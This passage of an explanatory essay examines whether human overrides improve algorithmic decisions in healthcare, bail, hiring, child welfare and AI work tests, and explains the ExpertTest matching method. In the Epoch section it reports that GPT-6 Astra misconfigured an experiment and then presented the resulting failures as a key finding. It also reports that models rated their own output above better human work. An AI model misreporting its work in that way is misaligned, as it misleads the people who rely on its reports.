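Each algorithm was the best at predicting its own target, so a hospital that compared them on how well they predicted total costs would have bought the one that found the least illness and the fewest Black patients.

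A simulation in the study replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used hindsight about how ill each patient turned out to be, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what an algorithm could achieve in practice.

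These numbers are for the algorithm as it was more than ten years ago. When the researchers contacted its maker, the company repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried changing only the algorithm's target, to one that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, and they began working on a better version for a future release.

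Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm's goal, since they could see patients' records and the doctors' responses largely decided who joined the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Drawing lots among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference consistent with chance in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

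The doctors did no better than the lottery at finding illness in general. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under the lottery and 6.4% under the rule that picked the patients with the worst predicted health. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so this is not a clean test of the doctors' judgement. But the result doesn't suggest that people who know the real goal will correct a machine that was given the wrong one. The improvement came from people who questioned the target, and changing the target changes every patient's score at once.

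### A nurse with two aims

Cost was a poor stand-in for illness. A machine can also mislead when it is trained on an outcome everybody agrees is worth having, if the decision serves other aims too. Kleinberg and colleagues, in their study of bail, call this omitted-payoff bias. The machine appears to do better than people because the comparison leaves out something else people were trying to achieve.

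Suppose a clinic can make 100 home visits a month and records only whether patients go back into hospital. A machine chooses the patients whose return to hospital a visit is most likely to prevent, and these are mostly patients with heart failure. One nurse chooses patients in severe pain, because she also wants to keep pain from getting out of control at home. Another nurse chooses the patients who ask most insistently.

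| Who gets the 100 visits | Readmissions prevented | Pain crises prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: 100 heart patients | 30 | 5 |
| Nurse who chooses patients in pain | 20 | 40 |
| Nurse who chooses insistent patients | 20 | 10 |
| Mixed rule: 80 heart patients, 20 patients in pain | 28 | 12 |

On the clinic's only measure, both nurses do a third worse than the machine. Whether the nurse who chooses patients in pain really does worse depends on how much a pain crisis matters. Let *w* be the harm of one pain crisis divided by the harm of one readmission. Her visits prevent harm worth 20 + 40*w* readmissions, and the machine's prevent 30 + 5*w*. She does more good when

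20 + 40*w* > 30 + 5*w*,

which means when *w* is more than 2/7, or about 0.29. If a pain crisis is half as bad as a readmission, her visits are worth 40 readmissions and the machine's 32.5.

The same reasoning can make a machine look worse than it is. If the clinic recorded only pain crises, the machine would seem almost useless, although it prevents more readmissions than either nurse.

### When "other aims" is an excuse

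The clinic's record can't distinguish the two nurses, since each prevented 20 readmissions. The nurse who visited insistent patients could also say that she was thinking about pain. Anybody whose decisions turn out badly could make a similar claim, and if we had to accept every such claim, no evidence could ever show that a person decides worse than a machine. A nurse who says she had another aim therefore has to name it, preferably before anyone knows the results, and someone has to check that her decisions served it.

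The obvious first step is to measure the aim. In the example, this shows that one nurse prevented 40 pain crises and the nurse who visited insistent patients prevented 10. But the machine prevented only 5, so the second nurse could still claim to have accepted some readmissions in exchange for less pain.

Researchers can test that claim by looking for another choice that would have done better on both aims. The mixed rule prevents 28 readmissions and 12 pain crises, compared with her 20 and 10, so the clinic should prefer it however much it cares about pain. No alternative beats the other nurse's choices on both aims, because every visit moved from a patient in pain to a heart patient prevents fewer pain crises. The bail researchers used similar reasoning when they checked violent crime and racial disparities.

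A person should also give the aim roughly the same weight from one decision to the next. Suppose the nurse accepts two extra readmissions on Monday to prevent one pain crisis, then on Friday refuses to accept one extra readmission to prevent five crises. Unless some difference between the patients explains this, no single value of *w* fits both decisions, and at least one of them was a mistake. This check works even if the clinic has never decided what *w* should be.

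People can consistently pursue a bad aim. A doctor who always saves places for her friends is consistent, but her hospital would want to stop her. Requiring people to state their aims gives others a chance to reject those aims.

All of this depends on having data about the other aim. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the algorithm's scores with illness because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients. They had no measure of other things the doctors may have cared about, such as which patients would make good use of a nurse's help. The doctors may have chosen well by that standard, but their choices give us no reason to think so until somebody measures it.

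The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programme was meant to help patients, and the sickest are not always those whom extra care would help most. To find out who would benefit, hospitals would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the programme, which is much harder than predicting how ill they will be. Hospitals instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Changing the target from cost to illness brought the algorithm closer to the programme's goal, but it still did not predict who would benefit.

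Once a person can show that her decisions serve another aim, her employer can often give that aim to the machine. If the clinic starts recording pain crises and settles on a value for *w*, it can train the machine to prevent both kinds of harm, and the machine may soon choose better than the nurse. Her advantage is likely to last longer if the aim is hard to record or the clinic can't agree on how much it matters.

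### Work that is hard to score

Some work has no outcome that a computer can look up. A research report can contain correct figures and still miss the main finding, and a chart can be accurate but too crowded to read. Developers often measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Tasks with a clear right answer are easier to score, so benchmarks tend to favour them. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected models that score higher to be more useful in practice, but found the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job.

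Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to test models on something closer to a whole job by giving them its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of tests published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then graded the results against a list of the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet.

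A newer group of models did no better at finishing the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, which Epoch graded by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. These two models are roughly tied for first place on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a manager who relied on the index would have had no warning of the 17-point gap.

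A model can score 82% and still finish nothing to the required standard. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. In October the leading models scored 65%, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. It adds that the models may have earned their marks on the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

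In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher who saw so many missing answers would have suspected the set-up first.

Other errors were more about communication. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but produced a chart so full of information that its message was hard to see, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer who asked these models to grade the work would probably miss many of the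 faults that Epoch's staff found.

Epoch is a single employer, and its staff judged the models by their own standards. Some of their criticisms, such as that of the crowded chart, may reflect house style. This objection doesn't apply to the faulty experiment, because any research group would want to know that its main finding came from a wrong setting.

The tests also leave out some work that models can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore covers only the remaining tasks.

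Different employers may also find different models more useful. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Astra came well behind Fable 5.2 at Epoch, but that result reflects Epoch's work and may not hold elsewhere.

Evidence from a wider range of work also favours people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder reports that the best agent met that standard on 16.1% of 240 projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Developers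 have released stronger models since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

Both tests define success by a person's work or standard. A model would lose marks for doing something better if the judges didn't recognise the improvement, just as the nurse lost marks for preventing pain. The judges should therefore have to say what is wrong with the machine's work, as the nurse has to name her other aim. Epoch's rubric helps because it makes graders consider one stated requirement at a time.

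An earlier trial at Epoch AI, from February 2026, relied more on overall impressions. A researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about the results. He thought the article looked acceptable on the surface but was "off" in its style and facts, and said he would rather rewrite it from scratch. Someone else can check the facts, and Epoch could test his judgement of the style by showing readers his version and the model's without telling them which was which.

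## How often are people right when they overrule the machine?

To count good and bad overrides, we need to know what would have happened without them. That is easy when a decision doesn't affect the facts. If a doctor and a machine disagree about whether a bone is broken, a better scan can settle it later.

A bail decision affects what happens next, so when a judge jails someone against the algorithm's advice, nobody can see whether that person would have offended if released. Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York faced this problem, called selective labels. Overrides that free someone can mislead too. Those defendants will probably offend more often than the ones the judge frees on the algorithm's advice, because it scored them as riskier to begin with. A fair test would compare them with the people she jailed in their place, but how those people would have behaved if released is unknown.

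### Bail judges and their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic American city. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges, who were free to ignore it, released 54% of the people it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing, so the results of about half their overrides were missing because of selective labels.

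The researchers also had to separate skill from leniency. A judge who thinks jail should be rarer may release more people than the algorithm recommends, and see more crime simply for that reason. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

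| Decision | Defendants | Would miss court or commit a new offence if free | Does anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 11 | Yes |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | 0 | No |
| Both jail | 10 | 2 | No |

The judge releases 80 people, and 13 of them (about 16%) get into trouble. The algorithm would also have released 80, but only 11 (about 14%) would have got into trouble. The whole difference comes from the 20 cases in which they disagree. Even choosing 80 people at random would have done better than this judge on average, because the rate among all 100 defendants is 15%.

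In real data, the zero in the third row is missing, so Angelova and colleagues estimated that figure from other judges' cases. As in New York, the court assigned cases almost at random, here among the judges who worked a given shift. If one judge released everybody with a low score, her cases would show how low-scoring defendants behave in general, including the ones that stricter judges jail. Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers compared all 62, looked at how misconduct changed with the share of low-scoring defendants each judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They did this for a range of score cut-offs.

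On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. An estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if everyone had been freed, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. These estimates suggest that the defendants kept in jail would have behaved better than those released.

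When Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they again reported that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the working paper.

The result depends on extending a trend beyond what most judges do. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

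Having other aims doesn't seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm, either. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, though they may care about some kinds more than others. Angelova and colleagues found much the same when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have given up accuracy for racial fairness.

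An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true share could be zero. The algorithm was also simple, and a more sophisticated model would have beaten about 95% of the judges.

The evidence that some judges override better than others is stronger. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and, after adjusting for statistical noise, found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves. A judge who appeared one point worse than another in the early cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later ones. If successful overrides were only luck, as Millar and Kerr argue, judges' early performance would not have predicted their later performance.

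### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar levels of risk. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges did better than their model, so they must have been getting something useful from other information. Other information seems to have made the weaker judges' decisions worse, since they did worse than their model.

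Most of this information was in a written report. Judges usually decided from it before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Besides the algorithm's inputs, the report might mention that the defendant had no telephone, lived in another state or posed a threat to a witness. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact was very useful for predicting misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports contained warnings that did predict it.

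In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. At the same risk score, the weaker judges demanded money bail about 10 percentage points more often, and the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drugs or alcohol.

News about other defendants also affected the weaker judges. After they heard a case in which someone out on bail had been arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant.

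These comparisons are less certain than the main result. The researchers counted a judge as one of the better ones if she had more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, so the group probably includes some judges who don't.

### Managers who hired against the test

Employers also face the problem of selective labels, since they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked.

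The firms cared most about how long people stayed. Half of their workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. Once a workplace introduced the test, the people it hired stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. They should have ended up with better workers if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same workplace with similar applicants, a manager one standard deviation above the average for exceptions (roughly, higher than five managers in six) hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

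The researchers could not see job offers, so managers might have hired yellow applicants only after every green one had declined. This is less likely because the pattern also held when there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies. Managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output figures for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions raised output by much.

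Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, which gives some evidence of how long passed-over applicants would have stayed. The green ones stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and the yellow ones about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

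These results don't show that every exception was a mistake. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and those few exceptions may have been good ones. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs, where it is harder to test applicants for the work.

### When the override changes the outcome

Parole officers in Georgia seem at first to do better. An algorithm recommends how closely they should supervise each person, and they can choose a stricter or looser level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a cut-off between levels. Within three years, 62% of parolees were arrested again when officers followed the recommendation, compared with 55% when officers chose stricter supervision and 63% when they chose looser. Assamidanov and Powell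 used differences between officers to estimate cause and effect, and concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and looser ones made no detectable difference.

But closer supervision may prevent crime no matter who receives it. If so, officers could have picked parolees for it at random and still reduced reoffending. The study supports more supervision, but it doesn't show that officers knew who needed it.

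A randomised trial in Colorado gives better evidence that people can use a machine's advice selectively. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, worked with a county whose social workers meet each weekday morning, in teams of about five, to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see a risk score only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children. As in Allegheny County, the score ran from 1 to 20 and was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services. It did not use the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud.

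Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on whether anyone investigated the family. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. Harm was also 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. The index result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the injury result just misses it.

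The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of the children with or without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the workers from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what was new.

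They had good reason not to follow the score mechanically. It predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, not whether another investigation would help. Among the highest-scoring children, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year.

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group of children for whom the algorithm alone decided. Grimon and Mills estimate from the trial's data that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate matters most for overrides, but it is less secure than the finding that the score helped the teams.

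The social workers knew about an allegation that the algorithm had no access to, knew what the score left out, and talked each case over. The bail judges mostly worked alone from a page that already contained the algorithm's inputs. Any of these differences might explain why the social workers overruled the algorithm well and the judges badly, but the two studies can't show which of them mattered.

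### A hundred experiments with people and AI

Laboratory experiments avoid selective labels, because the researchers know the right answer to every question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

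Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone, and 0.64 above people alone. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 2.3 and 6.4 points. So AI usually helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would have been better still.

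The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The contrast is easy to see in one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Pictures of birds |
|---|---|---|
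| People alone | 55% right | 81% right |
| AI alone | 73% right | 73% right |
| People with AI | 69% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people working alone were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This explanation fits the results, but the analysis did not test it directly.

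The experiments varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Combining people and machines tended to worsen results when people chose from a fixed set of answers and to improve them when people created something, such as a text or an image, though the improvement could have been due to chance. Margondai and colleagues also warn that most of the experiments used simple systems from before today's language models, so the results may not apply to these newer models.

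*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that covers generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results, and the October 2026 version includes 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't include a test of the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact numbers may change. The overall pattern is still the same as in the earlier analysis, even though almost all the studies are different and the AI systems are newer.

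The update casts some doubt on the gains from giving AI to people who outperform it. In the new experiments, AI raised people's performance by a wide margin when it was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. The update also found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned the parts in advance. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

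### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

People working with a machine can make the joint decision worse in two ways. They may accept the machine's answer when it is wrong (automation bias), or reject it when it is right because they distrust machines or trust themselves too much (algorithm aversion).

Whether it does more harm to overrule the machine when it is right or to accept its answer when it is wrong depends on who is better at the task. Campagner and colleagues' theorem implies that a person working with a better machine will do worse than the machine alone if bad overrides outnumber good ones. In the hotel task, the pair scored 4 percentage points below the AI, so people must have made four more bad overrides than good ones for every 100 reviews. When the person is the better judge, the main danger is accepting too many of the machine's mistakes.

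The bail judges and hiring managers mostly rejected the machine's advice too often, and the radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Margondai and colleagues, by contrast, call automatic acceptance the dominant failure when people work with AI. Although a doctor blindly following a wrong answer is more memorable, unwarranted rejection does more harm when the machine is usually right.

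*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which suggests that people don't reject machines on principle. But someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it too little weight.

People also have reasons to follow a machine besides its accuracy. Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges by letting them share the blame if a defendant they free commits a crime.

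Public pressure can also push judges towards the machine. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the election. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour. Making people more accountable for their overrides may therefore make them more cautious but no more accurate.

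### Finding and training people who override well

Some people are better at overriding than others, but it is hard to tell who from their backgrounds. Among the bail judges, years of experience, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, which Angelova and colleagues suggest might reflect a habit of deciding fast. The number of overrides is not a reliable sign of skill either. Hiring managers who made many exceptions did worse, but judges who overrode often did no worse than those who seldom did.

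An employer could use track records instead, since the judges' past performance predicted their later performance, but this takes a lot of cases. Each judge had about 610 on average, with roughly 110 overrides, and Angelova and colleagues still consider most of the individual estimates too imprecise to be a reliable measure of a particular judge's performance. A doctor who overruled a machine twice a week would need about a year to reach 110 overrides. Records may be more useful for deciding how much freedom to give a whole group than for identifying its best members.

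There is less evidence on whether training helps. Angelova and colleagues propose training judges to concentrate on the facts that the better judges use, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test this. They also point to a government-funded forecasting tournament, in which attempts to improve people's forecasts worked mainly by making the forecasts less erratic. That is encouraging, because erratic use of extra information was one of the weaker judges' main faults. The Colorado workers had all practised on examples of cases where the score alone would mislead them, so we can't tell from the trial how much this training helped.

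Practice alone is unlikely to be enough when people can't find out whether they were right. A judge who jails harmless people, for example, can keep making the same mistake for her whole career.

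## How can one test whether people add anything to a machine's decisions?

Comparing people's accuracy with a machine's doesn't show whether they can improve its decisions, though an organisation deciding whether its staff may overrule a machine will probably start with that comparison. The two nurses on the ward both forecast far worse than the machine, but only one of them could improve its forecasts. Amin and colleagues note that an AI can become more accurate merely by making better use of information the person already has. A person can likewise become more accurate by making better use of information the machine already has, without adding anything to its decisions.

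Measuring how well people and the machine do together is more useful, but it does not separate whether people have useful information from whether they use it well. Training or a better way of combining people's answers with the machine's might help if people misuse the information they have, but neither will help if they have none.

### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues designed a test, called ExpertTest, to detect whether experts use information that a machine lacks. Suppose a machine has identical data on two patients, so it has to treat them alike. A doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to have needed hospital. She may have noticed something, or she may have been lucky. If doctors choose correctly in nearly all such pairs, luck becomes an implausible explanation.

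The test begins by assuming that the person adds nothing. Let *X* be the machine's inputs, *Ŷ* the person's decision and *Y* the outcome. The assumption is that

Pr(*Y* | *X*, *Ŷ*) = Pr(*Y* | *X*),

which means that anyone who knows the inputs learns nothing more about the outcome from the person's decision. If so, it is pure chance which of two matching patients received which decision, and exchanging the decisions should do no harm on average. The test checks this in five steps.

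1. Pair up cases that have the same inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
2. Count the person's errors in these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the person's two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and work out how often the swapped data have fewer errors than the real data, counting each tie as half.

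The result, τ, is roughly the chance that someone with no extra information would have done as well as the person did. Researchers usually want τ to be below 5% before they conclude that the person had extra information.

Five invented pairs are enough to do this by hand. In each pair, one patient needed hospital and the other didn't.

| Pair | Patient who needed hospital | Patient who didn't | Errors | Errors after a swap |
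|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admitted | Sent home | 0 | 2 |
| B | Admitted | Sent home | 0 | 2 |
| C | Admitted | Sent home | 0 | 2 |
| D | Sent home | Admitted | 2 | 0 |
| E | Admitted | Admitted | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three errors. Pair E can't affect the result, because she made the same decision for both patients. The coin tosses for the other four pairs can fall in 16 equally likely ways.

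| Total errors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ways | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Only one of the 16 ways gives fewer than three errors, and four give exactly three, so τ is (1 + 4/2)/16, or about 19%. A doctor who chose blindly would do this well about one time in five, so these pairs are weak evidence that she knew anything. If she had made 12 good choices and 4 bad ones, the same proportions over four times as many pairs, τ would be about 2.5%.

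This calculation doesn't use the machine's own predictions, so a positive result applies to every algorithm limited to the same inputs, however sophisticated. A hospital can also match patients on the machine's output instead of its inputs, which tests whether doctors add anything to that particular machine.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on simulated forecasts by someone like the first nurse, who knows an unrecorded fact but handles the recorded one crudely. Her average squared error was 2.67, twice the machine's 1.33. With 100 pairs from 1,000 cases, the test still detected her extra information in 94% of the simulations. When the researchers also matched cases on the unrecorded fact, so that she had nothing to add, the test raised a false alarm in only 3%.

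### Doctors and patients with internal bleeding

They then applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor has to decide quickly whether to admit such a patient. The machine here is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points table that runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts, including blood pressure, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

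The researchers counted patients as needing hospital care if they had urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Admitted, of those who needed hospital | Sent home, of those who didn't |
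|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's judgement | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is right most often, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital care. Admitting only patients who score above 2 is more realistic. That would send home 43% of the patients who didn't need hospital care and 3% of those who did, while the doctors sent home 24% and 1% respectively. Based on this table alone, a hospital could reasonably decide to use the score and stop asking the doctors.

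The swaps give a different impression of the doctors. Every pair matched exactly, except for 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that remove errors | Swaps that add errors | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 1 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 2 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 4 | 66 | below 0.001 |

In all but 44 of the 1,000 pairs, the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors made the same decision for both, so swapping the decisions would not change the number of errors. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed hospital and sent home the one who didn't. Someone choosing blindly would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. The finding doesn't depend on which kind of error is worse, because swapping the decisions in any of the 44 pairs adds or removes one error of each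 kind.

When the researchers matched patients on the score, the split was 36 to 3. They also matched patients on exact blood-test and blood-pressure readings, which the score reduces to a few broad bands. No two patients matched exactly, but in the 1,000 closest pairs the split was still 36 to 6.

The test can't identify what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners, which make bleeding worse, as one possibility. The score doesn't include them, and a patient's record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask. The doctors could also have used other facts from the record, in which case an algorithm with more than nine inputs might have done the same. If one of the three hospitals saw sicker patients and admitted more of them, the test would count this as information too, although the hospital could easily be added as an input. The result therefore shows that doctors knew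 something beyond the nine inputs, but not whether a machine with more inputs could match them.

Admission can also affect the outcome. A patient may be treated in hospital for a bleed that would have stopped by itself at home, and the study would count him as needing hospital only if the doctor admitted him. This makes the doctors' choices look better than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on treatment, and that patients wrongly sent home would often come back. But they could see only returns to the same hospital group. The problem may explain part of the result, but by a rough calculation, blind choices could produce the full split of 42 to 2 only if the records missed more than nine in ten of the patients sent home who would have counted as needing hospital if admitted.

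### Too few pairs, or poor ones

A machine with hundreds of inputs makes close matches hard to find, and poor matches cause false alarms. If one patient in a pair has slightly lower blood pressure, a doctor may admit her for that reason, and the machine can see it too. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1).

Here α is the chosen threshold, such as 5%, *L* is the number of pairs and *K* is the number of times the test reshuffles the data. The number ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin toss, and is zero when every match is exact. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.01, the middle term is 63%, so the guarantee is weak unless the matches are almost perfect. In a simulation with 500 cases, three inputs and a person who knew nothing extra, the test gave a false alarm every time when it used all 250 possible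 pairs.

Using only the best matches leaves few pairs, so the test may miss real knowledge. In another simulation, every pair contained one good and one bad outcome, and the person gave different answers for the two cases. With 150 pairs, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting someone who chose correctly 60% of the time. With 25 pairs, the person had to choose correctly about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection. In the real data, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients were informative. At that rate, getting 150 informative pairs would take nearly 7,000 patients.

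An advantage that comes from rare facts is the hardest to detect. If a doctor's only advantage comes from a sign that turns up in one patient in 1,000, about two of the 2,000 patients in those pairs would have it. A negative result is therefore poor evidence against broken-leg overrides, which depend on rare facts.

### When the decision is meant to change the outcome

The test assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, so it doesn't suit much of the work in which people overrule machines. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to college advising, where the aim is to change the outcome. At Georgia State University, specially trained advisers met students regularly and could see a risk rating from software. In a randomised trial, their students graduated at a higher rate than those with ordinary advisers. But the trial compared whole programmes,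 so it couldn't show whether the advisers' choices about whom to help had made a difference.

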